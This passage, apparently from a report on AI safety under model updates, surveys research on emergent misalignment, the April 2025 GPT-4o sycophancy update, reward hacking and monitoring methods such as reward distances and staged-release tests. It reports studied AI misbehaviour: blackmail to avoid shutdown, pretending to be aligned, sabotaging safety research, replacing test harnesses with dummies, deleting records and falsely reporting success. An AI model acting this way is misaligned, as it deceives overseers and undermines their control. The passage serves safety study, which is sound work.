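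In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. For each subject they built sets of 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Training on any of the sets with wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while training on the sets with correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

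Fine-tuning had much the same effect on versions of GPT-4o without safety training, so it was not simply erasing that training. Reinforcement learning also had this effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when it rewarded wrong answers. Rewards contain far less information than written examples, so this result suggests that training strengthened some general representation of bad behaviour that the model already had.

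The effect also appears in smaller models. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent. These rates can't be used to rank the models, because the datasets and grading differed.

### Why narrow training spreads

The leading explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones, from the text it first trains on. Fine-tuning on bad car advice can reduce the training error by making a malicious character more active, and that character then gives bad advice about everything. As with the coin at the end of every level, the training examples fit both "give bad advice about cars" and "be a bad character".

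Wang and colleagues looked for these characters with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity suppressed their misalignment.

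*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a stronger test. The researchers found a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning, and blocked them throughout the fine-tuning run. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero. Adding the same directions to an untouched model made it misaligned. Misalignment still fell to zero after the researchers removed the directions' overlap with one associated with ordinary assistant behaviour, which suggests that blocking them did not merely damage the assistant.

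This does not explain why training produces the broad solution when a narrow one would also fit the examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite earlier evidence that the broad solution is easier to reach and more stable. They tried to steer training away from it by varying the learning rate in several patterns, but no run reached a similar training error with much less misalignment. They tested this on one model and one dataset of risky financial advice.

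They also found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how badly it answered afterwards. The spread is therefore partly predictable, but only with access to the model's internals.

### Updates that pass the usual tests

Most fine-tuning does not have such drastic effects. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on several sets of human-written text, including vulnerable functions from real software. Once they excluded models that had become incoherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. Zhang and colleagues, however, report broad misalignment in other models trained on human answers to chemistry questions. Even the most upvoted answers caused it, though the most downvoted did more harm. The results may differ partly because the two groups treated incoherent answers differently.

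Small updates can also repair a model. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused in a GPT-4o model by training it on 120 examples of secure code. Mixing in good data from the start helped too. In datasets of 6,000 examples, their tests detected misalignment only once about 25% of the health advice was wrong or 75% of the code was insecure.

Dubiński and colleagues tested similar models with prompts that resembled the bad training data. Their coding-style prompt only told the model to write its answer as a Python string.

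| Training of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, usual prompts | Misaligned answers, coding-style prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 good chat examples | Near zero | 0.41% |

Later training on good examples removed nearly all the misalignment, while mixing good and bad examples mostly hid it. Prompts that resembled the class-teaching requests also revealed some misalignment in models trained on one of Betley's control datasets. With such prompts, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but GPT-4o only 0.3%.

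A single word can be enough to trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which only the fish recipes, 20% of the total, were poisonous. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. The prompts are almost identical, but the change of word is structural in the terms used here, because it introduces a feature that always accompanied poison in training.

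### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Deliberately bad training data is an artificial case. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-documented failure of an ordinary update. The company had expected the update to be fairly subtle, but it made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

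OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

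A made-up example shows how a modest shift in weights can do this. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9.

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 60% | 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The preferred answer switches when the weight on the primary signal falls below two thirds. As with the loud machine, the new choice scores only slightly higher on the training reward but may be much worse for people. OpenAI has not published its actual weights or any tests of each change's contribution, so the explanation of the cause is still the company's own reconstruction.

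Before the launch, the new model generally did well in tests on fixed sets of prompts. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no deployment test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model because of the positive results.

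The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because OpenAI's usual measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward. If people tend to rate flattery highly in the moment, a model trained on their ratings will also score well on them. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI similarly said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

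OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The full return to the earlier version began on Monday and took about 24 hours. OpenAI listed several lessons, including that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

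### The same model in chat and with tools

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how training scores a task instead of doing the task, such as by writing a program that exits with a success code before any test has run. The researchers taught models about such tricks, then trained them on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The models learned to cheat and also became broadly misaligned. They sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned.

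The researchers then gave the models ordinary safety training, based on human preferences and chat-style prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests. That percentage is relative to the earlier level, so a model that had misbehaved in 10% of cases could still do so in 7%. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the training had worked completely.

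Anthropic found the same weakness in models it had released. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the relevant safety training was chat without tools. This had been enough for models that people used mainly for chat, but not for agents.

Other studies have compared what models say with what they do. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gave models identical prompts with and without tools. Models that refused in text committed substantially more violations when they had tools. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on simulated work in regulated fields such as finance and medicine. All six sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then refused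 the request in their final message. Changing a few sentences of the system prompt changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and 57 in the most sensitive. The benchmark includes adversarial requests, so these figures do not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

Longer tasks bring further problems. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed recent models in simulated jobs. In one case, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing a company. It sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, drafted a reply that left out a $35,000 payment to the founder, and deleted the record of that payment. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes. Each request went a little further than the last, and a test of only the final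 request could have recorded a refusal and missed the earlier actions.

In another simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a research project, secretly replaced a data file with zeros and reported that the run had succeeded. It did something similar in many of its 20 runs. Several other models also interfered without permission, but they almost always told the team. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and did not run chat versions for comparison, so their cases show what can go wrong in long tasks but not how much the move from chat contributed.

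### Safety training that carried over

*Teaching Claude Why* also contains some of the best evidence that training in chat can improve behaviour in agents. Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 30 million tokens (word fragments) of scenarios in which the assistant always behaved well. Although these scenarios closely resembled their agentic tests, misalignment fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the training scenarios also explained its ethical reasons, misalignment fell to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

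They then got the same result with 3 million tokens of plain chat, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. The assistant in those examples used no tools and faced no dilemma itself. The model trained on this advice also did better in a broader audit than the models trained on test-like scenarios. The quality of the answers mattered most. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misalignment was 19%.

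Adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to chat-based training tasks also gave a small but significant improvement on the agentic tests, even when the tools were not useful for the tasks. Chat training therefore carried over to agentic work when the examples taught reasons that apply in both settings, or when the prompts looked less uniformly like chat.

Trained behaviour can also survive later updates. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about AI systems that behave well, and the benefit persisted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness. According to *ClawSafety* (2026), a study by Plaut found that the effects of safety training in agents persisted through later helpfulness training. Plaut also found that the trade-off between safety and helpfulness differed between chat and agentic settings, so this persistence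 does not mean that one setting can substitute for the other.

### Reward hacking that stayed narrow

MacDiarmid's results came from Anthropic's models and private training tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. The models consistently learned to cheat but did not always become broadly misaligned. The table shows some of the worst runs. The models had learned about the tricks from documents, prompts, or both.

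| Model and source of the tricks | Misaligned answers in chat | Tried to block a monitoring system | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents and prompts | 4.4% | 3% | 71% |
| Olmo 7B, documents | 2.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 32B, prompts | 1.2% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompts | 1.3% | 18% | 4% |

The last two columns come from simulated office jobs. A low rate in chat is a poor predictor of the rate in either office test, and even those two tests rank the models differently. Some of the misbehaviour may not come from cheating, since an Olmo 7B model trained the same way but with no opportunity to cheat also became slightly more misaligned.

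Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found even less spread. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on varied coding tasks with exploitable scoring and, unlike MacDiarmid's group, did not tell the models about the exploits beforehand. The models discovered many exploits, including replacing the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

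The habit carried over only partly to new tasks. The trained models cheated more than the originals on unfamiliar coding problems and against a chess program. In a maze task, they rarely looked for the file containing the scoring rule, but they exploited it the few times they found it. On MacDiarmid's six misalignment tests, they scored about zero, apart from occasional failures by Kimi that predated training. Telling the models during training that cheating was evil did not change these results, even though they kept cheating.

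Both models could still become broadly misaligned, as they did after fine-tuning on insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that their models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general drive for reward or a bad character. Documents about reward hacking may teach a model to treat it as a single trait, and these models were not trained on any. The researchers also acknowledge that their training may have been too short or poorly tuned, so a longer run might have produced a broader change.

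How far cheating spreads also depends on the model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, fine-tuning on one set of exploits made GPT-OSS models use new exploits more often whether or not anyone asked them to cheat, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

A narrow test can understate the spread. Wang and colleagues studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, yet it was more likely than a comparison model to claim results from tools it did not have and to remove safety checks that slowed its work. Yudelson and Ivanov's negative result is stronger because they tested simulated jobs as well as chat.

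### Does the size of a change predict its effect?

The number of training examples poorly predicts how much a model's behaviour will change, since training on 6,000 secure answers had almost no effect while training on 6,000 insecure ones changed its behaviour broadly. Size is more useful for comparing versions of the same change. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as a model fitted its bad training data more closely. In the mixtures of insecure code and chat, misalignment under the coding-style prompt also rose with the share of insecure code. But on some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, so a developer cannot safely extrapolate from one test question.

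Small changes in the weights can have large effects too. Turner and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment with adapters as small as a rank-1 adapter on one weight matrix, about the smallest adjustment that standard fine-tuning methods allow. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking the persona directions in the weight updates, instead of in the internal activity, made no difference. Neither how far the weights moved nor which of these directions they moved in would have predicted the outcome.

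Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that only cheating could pass them. After 24 training steps, the model cheated almost every time and was broadly misaligned. They then repeated the training with two sentences added to the prompt, one of which said that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but it was about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat.

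Jose and Stastny also tried to convey the same message in advance with 56,000 synthetic documents, about 200 million tokens. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than without the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 in every run, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The two-sentence prompt, which had prevented the harm, accompanied every act of cheating during training, while the documents came earlier and may have strengthened the model's association between cheating and bad behaviour.

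The sentences do not reliably prevent misalignment. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested, whereas MacDiarmid's group reported a 75% to 90% reduction in misalignment, and Anthropic now uses the method in training Claude. In Dubiński and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, similar prompts kept models well behaved in ordinary tests, but repeating the prompt later, or sometimes using one with the opposite meaning, brought the misalignment back.

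Measuring what has changed inside a model may work better than measuring the size of the update. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, the feature for morally questionable characters separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. It also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the misalignment tests still showed 0%. The same happened in a GPT-4o model that was trained to cheat but passed those tests. But the researchers chose the feature because it tracked a kind of misalignment they already knew about, so it may miss other kinds of failure, such as sycophancy.

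## How to monitor a system that changes step by step

A developer who tracks a feature inside a model, or any other sign of how the model behaves, has to choose a baseline for each reading. If the developer compares each reading only with the previous version's, small losses can add up to a large one without any single comparison looking alarming.

### Twenty small losses

At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the machine that can break permanently has a value of 100 if it never breaks. Suppose twenty successive changes each add 0.001 to its chance of breaking per step.

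| Changes so far | Value | Loss against the previous version | Loss against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.0 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 83.5 | 8.3% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 66.9 | 6.6% | 33.1% |
| 10 | 50.3 | 5.0% | 49.7% |
| 20 | 33.6 | 3.3% | 66.4% |

A company that rejects any version more than 10% worse than its predecessor would approve all twenty changes. The results would look better over time, because each change removes a smaller share of what is left. If the company applied the same 10% limit but compared each version with the original, it would stop at the second change.

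Comparing a new version with the original also takes less data than comparing it with the previous version. Suppose an assistant fails at 1% of its tasks and each update adds 0.1 percentage points to that rate. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level needs about 163,000 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of one update. After twenty updates the failure rate is 3%, and the same test needs only about 770 tasks per version to detect the difference from the original.

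The company still needs the comparison with the previous version, because it shows which update did the damage. It can also reveal a drop that a comparison with the original would miss. If ten updates raise a system's value by 30% and the eleventh cuts that value by a fifth, the system is still 4% better than the original. Engineers have to keep the old versions working and run them in the current setting for both comparisons. A score recorded in the first building may differ from today's only because the second building is harder.

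### When a slow change is easier to follow

Small steps have an advantage if the system can adjust after each one. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) studies classifiers that start with labelled data from one period and then receive only unlabelled data as conditions change. One classifier learned to identify the gender of American high school seniors from portraits taken between 1905 and 1935. It was 98% accurate on other portraits from those years, but only 75% on portraits from 1969 to 1973.

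The researchers adapted the model by self-training, in which it labels new examples and then trains on those labels as if they were correct. They also tested the method on handwritten digits, which were nearly upright in the labelled data and rotated by 55 to 60 degrees at the end.

| Method | Accuracy on late portraits | Accuracy on rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75.3% | 31.9% |
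| Self-training on the final images only | 76.9% | 33.0% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images together | 78.9% | 38.0% |
| Self-training on one stage after another | 83.8% | 87.9% |

A model can keep up with gradually rotating digits by training on its own labels, because it still labels most digits correctly after each slight rotation. This does not help after a jump of 55 degrees, when most of its labels are wrong.

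The theory requires several conditions. At every stage, some linear classifier must separate the two classes with a margin, which is a gap between the boundary and the data. No example may move further than that margin in one step, and the proportions of the classes must stay the same. Then, apart from sampling error and the error of the best classifier at that stage, each step multiplies the loss by at most

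2 / (1 − shift/margin)

If every step moves the data by half the margin, the factor is 4, so a loss of 1% could grow to 64% in three steps. Even for tiny shifts, the factor is at least 2. The loss can in fact grow exponentially, since Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which it doubles every two steps even with unlimited unlabelled data. Under the stronger assumption that each class forms a round Gaussian cloud, a classifier that starts close to the best one can stay optimal throughout.

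Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, derive a bound in which errors add up instead of multiplying:

final error ≤ starting error + O(TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT))

T is the number of steps, Δ is the average distance between neighbouring stages, and n is the number of unlabelled examples per stage. The O notation omits constants and logarithmic factors. TΔ is the total length of the path, and T/√n is the error from learning on a finite sample at each step. In experiments on four datasets, the final error fell and then rose as the number of steps increased, so using too few or too many steps can increase the error.

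This bound limits the harm from gradual self-training but does not show that it helps. The same paper proves that an unchanged classifier's error can rise by at most a constant times the distance between two settings. The direct distance is never longer than the path, so a model that never adapts has a bound of the same form, without the T/√n term. The case for adapting in small steps therefore depends on Kumar's margin argument and on experiments. Newer experiments agree with the early results. In *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026), a method that follows a continuous path reached 97.0% on rotated digits, and removing the intermediate stage caused the largest drop in accuracy.

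*Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that intermediate data are often unavailable. The data must also contain cases that fall between the old and new conditions. In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues made the stages by replacing another 5% of the upright digits with strongly rotated ones each time. Neighbouring stages differed by only about 0.05 in total variation, yet final accuracy was 33.5%, no better than with a direct jump. A release that moves 5% of users to a new setting, then 10%, then 15%, has the same form. It limits how many people a failure can affect, but it gives the system no intermediate cases to learn from. The parcel robot would get such cases by working in a series of buildings with increasingly busy corridors.

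These methods depend on correct labels staying stable as the inputs change, as a seven remains a seven when rotated. *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026), for instance, assumes that the correct labels change smoothly along the path. Self-training also preserves any error present at the start. A reward model that scores parcels on the floor higher than parcels at reception would label new cases the same way and train on those labels, however slowly the building changed.

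### Monitoring inputs and visited states

The monitors that need the fewest resources compare recent inputs, or the states a system visits, with a sample from the old setting. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, describes two common types. The first uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. Engineers train it on normal data and treat a large reconstruction error as a warning. The second uses several networks trained to make the same prediction and measures how much their predictions vary. They tend to vary more where the networks had little training data or where the dynamics have changed.

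Neither method needs human labels, so both can react to the first unfamiliar input. However, a powerful autoencoder sometimes reconstructs unfamiliar inputs well, so a low error does not prove that an input is normal. An unfamiliar input may also be harmless. The robot policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* coped with a new table texture but mostly failed when the camera moved. If a detector reacts to both changes, an engineer cannot tell from its output which one matters.

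A monitor that tracks features separately can easily miss a change in how they correlate. Suppose half the corridors are carpeted and half are crowded in both of the robot's buildings, but the carpeted ones are quiet in the first building and crowded in the second. The monitor would record 50% for carpet and 50% for crowding both before and after the move. To detect the change, it would have to track how often carpeted corridors are crowded.

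An alarm also doesn't identify its cause. Wibowo and colleagues point out that an ordinary policy update changes which states a system visits even if its surroundings stay the same, and they describe finding the source of a shift from the data alone as an open problem. A dated log of every deliberate change to the model, the tools and the site at least gives engineers a list of possible causes. If the only change is in what the building's occupants want from the robot, no input monitor will detect it.

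### When reward models agree

Engineers can also train several reward models and ask a person to check the cases on which they disagree. This works if the models make different mistakes. Suppose two responses both have a true value of 5. Five reward models give the first response scores of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and the second 7.9, 8, 8, 8 and 8.1. Their average is right for the first response and 3 points too high for the second, but checking for disagreement flags only the first.

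*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a general result for judges whose errors have a shared part and an individual part. Averaging the judges' scores reduces the individual parts, and disagreement between judges measures only those parts. If the shared part varies from one response to another, the scores cannot reveal it without an outside reference or further assumptions about the errors.

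Reward models trained on ratings from the same people may all have learned to overrate flattery, and would then agree on the wrong answer. This weakens Gleave and colleagues' proposal to group reward models by similarity and trust larger groups more because several methods reached the same answer.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives a partial way to detect shared errors without labels, which is to pair each claim with its complement. If two overseers both accept "response A is better" and both accept "response B is better", they must share at least one error. Most pairs of models in the study shared some error of this kind. The check gives only a minimum for the amount of shared error, because two models that consistently favour flattery never contradict themselves. A separate detector trained to recognise false agreement could rank cases within one domain,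 but the pattern it relied on did not carry over evenly to unfamiliar data, so monitors can also fail under distribution shift.

### Three distances between rewards

When engineers retrain a reward model, they can measure how much the new reward differs from the old one. Simple subtraction is a poor measure because potential shaping can change reward values greatly without affecting behaviour. Three published distance measures remove such differences before comparing the rewards.

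EPIC, from Gleave and colleagues, replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn independently at random. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) to the first term and subtracts γΦ(s′) from the second, and the other shaping terms cancel in the same way. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1−ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

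The EPIC distance between two rewards can reveal a difference that does not show in behaviour. In one example, two rewards on a small grid lead to the same best route when every move succeeds, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. If the agent can slip, the best route detours around a cliff under only one of the rewards.

A small EPIC distance also limits regret, even under new dynamics, but the limit is very loose. It equals the distance times the size of the reward times 16K/(1−γ), where K depends on how well the sample covers the transitions that the best policies use. For 100 states, four actions and uniform sampling, the general guarantee is that K is at most 40,000. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of size 1, the distance must then be below about 0.0000016 to bring the limit under 100, which is the most that any policy could earn if no single reward exceeded 1.

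EPIC also evaluates rewards on impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward is unreliable there because its training data included nothing similar. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) address this with DARD, a distance that draws next states from a model of the environment. They tested both distances on a simulated robot arm, using a sample collected with random actions. By EPIC, a reward learned from comparisons was closer to the true reward than one learned from numerical labels (0.165 against 0.182), but policies trained on the comparison-based reward scored only 32.8, against 82.3 for the label-based one. DARD ordered the two correctly, with the label-based reward closer to the true reward (0.050 against 0.064). For monitoring, its disadvantage is that it assumes the dynamics will stay similar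 in deployment.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that also remove next-state redistribution. One version replaces the reward with

E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V is the value of each state under some fixed policy and the average is over the next states that can follow action a. The method then rescales both rewards and measures the gap. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way, and it gives both an upper and a lower limit on the worst regret. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, its correlation with regret was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

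The STARC distance depends on the dynamics used to calculate it. The hidden bonus and penalty for the two receptionists don't affect the distance while each signs for half the parcels, but they do if the split in the new building is 51 to 49. Engineers should therefore use the dynamics of the new setting, as Skalse and colleagues suggest.

| Distance | What it removes | What it needs | Main weakness for monitoring |
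|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Shaping, scale and constants | A broad sample of transitions | Relies on rewards for impossible transitions |
| DARD | Shaping, scale and constants | A model of the dynamics | Assumes similar dynamics in deployment |
| STARC | Shaping, scale, constants and next-state redistribution | Samples from the dynamics and estimated values | Estimating values can be expensive |

In practice, EPIC, DARD and STARC are all estimated from limited samples. A grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 transitions between pairs of squares, but a robot that moves one square at a time can experience fewer than 400 of them. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) found that such gaps distort EPIC and DARD, and they proposed an alternative that is less affected by them. STARC estimates can also be far from the true values. On a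 simulated arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two rewards whose real distance was zero. The estimates still put the test rewards in the expected order, so they are more useful for ranking than as absolute measurements.

When comparing two reward functions, the source of the samples can matter more than the distance formula. Gleave and colleagues built a reward, Mirage, that matches the true one everywhere except near a single spot behind a wall, where it is too high. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's path and 0.397 when measured on a mixture of expert and random behaviour. New policies trained on Mirage did very badly. The same problem may explain why *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found almost no overall correlation between EPIC distance to a reference reward and the benchmark score of the resulting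 policy. Its samples came only from competent policies, whereas a policy in training also visits many other states.

Outside a benchmark, nobody has the true reward to compare a reward model with. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends these distances mainly for datasets that include the true reward. A company can still measure how far each new reward model is from the last one and from the original. For all three distances, the distance from the original is at most the sum of the distances between successive versions, so twenty updates of 0.02 could move the reward by up to 0.4. A large total would be a reason to ask people which version is right, since the distance measures only how much the versions differ.

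### Asking people the right questions

Fresh human judgements from the new setting provide a check that is independent of the reward models. They can reveal a wrong ranking, an error that all the models share, or a change in what people want. About 680 randomly chosen comparisons are enough to estimate a reward model's accuracy to within 3 percentage points if it is near 80%. However, people cannot judge consequences they do not see, and their quick reactions may repeat the error that the company is trying to find, as thumbs-up ratings may have done before the GPT-4o update. The company should therefore include judgements that differ from the training signal, such as users' answers a week later about whether the advice helped.

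A random sample consists mostly of ordinary cases, on which competing rewards give the same predictions. Suppose reward A ranks leaving a delivery at reception 2 points above leaving it on the floor. Reward B reverses this ranking by the same margin, and the two rewards are otherwise identical. If every recipient is at their desk, both rewards predict the same data. In a Bayesian update, each observation then multiplies the odds between A and B by 1, so even a million deliveries would not change the odds.

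We can now show people a locked office and ask where they would like the parcel left. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reward A predicts that 88% will choose reception, and reward B predicts that 12% will. Each answer multiplies the odds in favour of one of the rewards by about 7.4. If one of them is correct, three answers are typically enough to move even odds to about 100 to 1 in its favour.

Engineers can search for such questions systematically. They first train several reward models that fit the old data about equally well but differ in their design or in the features they can use. They then search the situations that the new setting makes possible for cases where the models rank the options in opposite orders. People judge those cases first, starting with the ones that are common or where a mistake would be serious. Choosing the most informative environments for demonstrations applies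 the same idea. Some questions should still be chosen at random, because all the models may have left out the same thing.

### How many interactions a staged release needs

Some failures appear only in use, so companies often release a new version to a small group first. If each interaction fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n interactions is (1−p)^n. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure therefore requires about 3/p interactions.

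| Failure rate | Interactions needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

A chat assistant with 100,000 conversations a day in the first stage would reach 30,000 interactions in less than a day, while a parcel robot making 200 deliveries a day would need 150 days. Even 30,000 interactions without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. A service with 10 million interactions a day could still have nearly 1,000 failures a day.

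The calculation assumes that someone recognises each failure. If reviewers notice only half of them, the release needs about 60,000 interactions. It also assumes that failures occur independently across interactions. A failure might instead affect one user in 10,000, every time that person uses the system. If 300 users account for all 30,000 interactions, the chance that the group includes an affected user is only 3%. Detecting failures with delayed effects also takes time, since a day of heavy use cannot reveal damage that takes a month to appear.

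Knowing where a failure might occur greatly reduces the number of deliveries needed to detect it. Suppose 1 in 100 deliveries goes to a locked office, and the robot mishandles 1 in 100 of those. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so engineers would need about 30,000 deliveries in an ordinary release to detect the problem. If they suspected locked offices and tested only those, they would need 299. But if the first stage covers a floor where offices are never locked, it will not reveal the problem however many deliveries the robot makes.

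### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

A company that checks its results every day and stops at the first worrying one will often stop when nothing is wrong. This can happen when two versions perform equally well and engineers repeat a test with a 5% false-alarm rate at evenly spaced times as the data accumulate.

| Number of checks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
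| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

Each check is another chance for random variation to exceed the threshold, so with enough checks a false alarm becomes practically certain. The risk grows faster with separate measures than with repeated checks on the same data. With twenty independent measures, each tested at a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error among the checks. For twenty planned checks, a threshold of 0.25% each keeps the total below 5% but makes each check less sensitive.

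With a sequential test, a company can check a release continuously. Suppose a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable and 1 in 1,000 is not. The test keeps a score of how many times more likely the data are at the bad rate than at the acceptable one. The score starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 10, because a failure is ten times as likely at the bad rate, and each success multiplies it by 0.999/0.9999, or about 0.9991. The company stops the release if the score reaches 20, which takes at least two failures. Two within the first 1,787 interactions are enough. If the acceptable rate is the true one, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the company checks. If the bad rate is the true one, the score reaches 20 after about 2,800 interactions on average.

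This test suits a new release better than a system that has been running well for months. After 10,000 successes, the score is about 0.0001. If the failure rate then rises to 1 in 1,000, the test needs about 9,200 more interactions on average to detect the change, because the new failures must first offset the long record of successes. A CUSUM test, a standard method of drift detection, avoids this delay by never letting the score fall below 1. It detects the same deterioration within about 2,800 interactions on average, whenever it begins. But it also produces false alarms for as long as the system runs, in this case about one per 70,000 interactions.

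The acceptable rate in either test should stay the same from version to version. If the company resets it to the latest version's rate, gradual increases can pass every test, as the twenty changes to the machine did.

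## Rules that decide which changes need a new evaluation

A company that updates its system every week can't run a full evaluation each time, so regulators and AI developers have written rules for deciding which changes need one. Each rule uses a criterion that is easier to establish than the system's objective, such as the computing power used in training, the product's intended purpose or the months since the last test. Most of these rules were written to address medical safety or dangerous capabilities rather than learned objectives, but they affect when anyone would check whether the objective has changed.

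Three changes, each of which can matter, make useful test cases. A company could fine-tune a language model on 6,000 examples, and narrow fine-tuning sometimes changes behaviour broadly. It could leave the model alone but let it send emails, and safety training in chat may carry over only partly to work with tools. Or it could offer the same product to teenagers instead of office workers, and teenagers may want things that office workers rarely asked for.

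### Changes approved in advance

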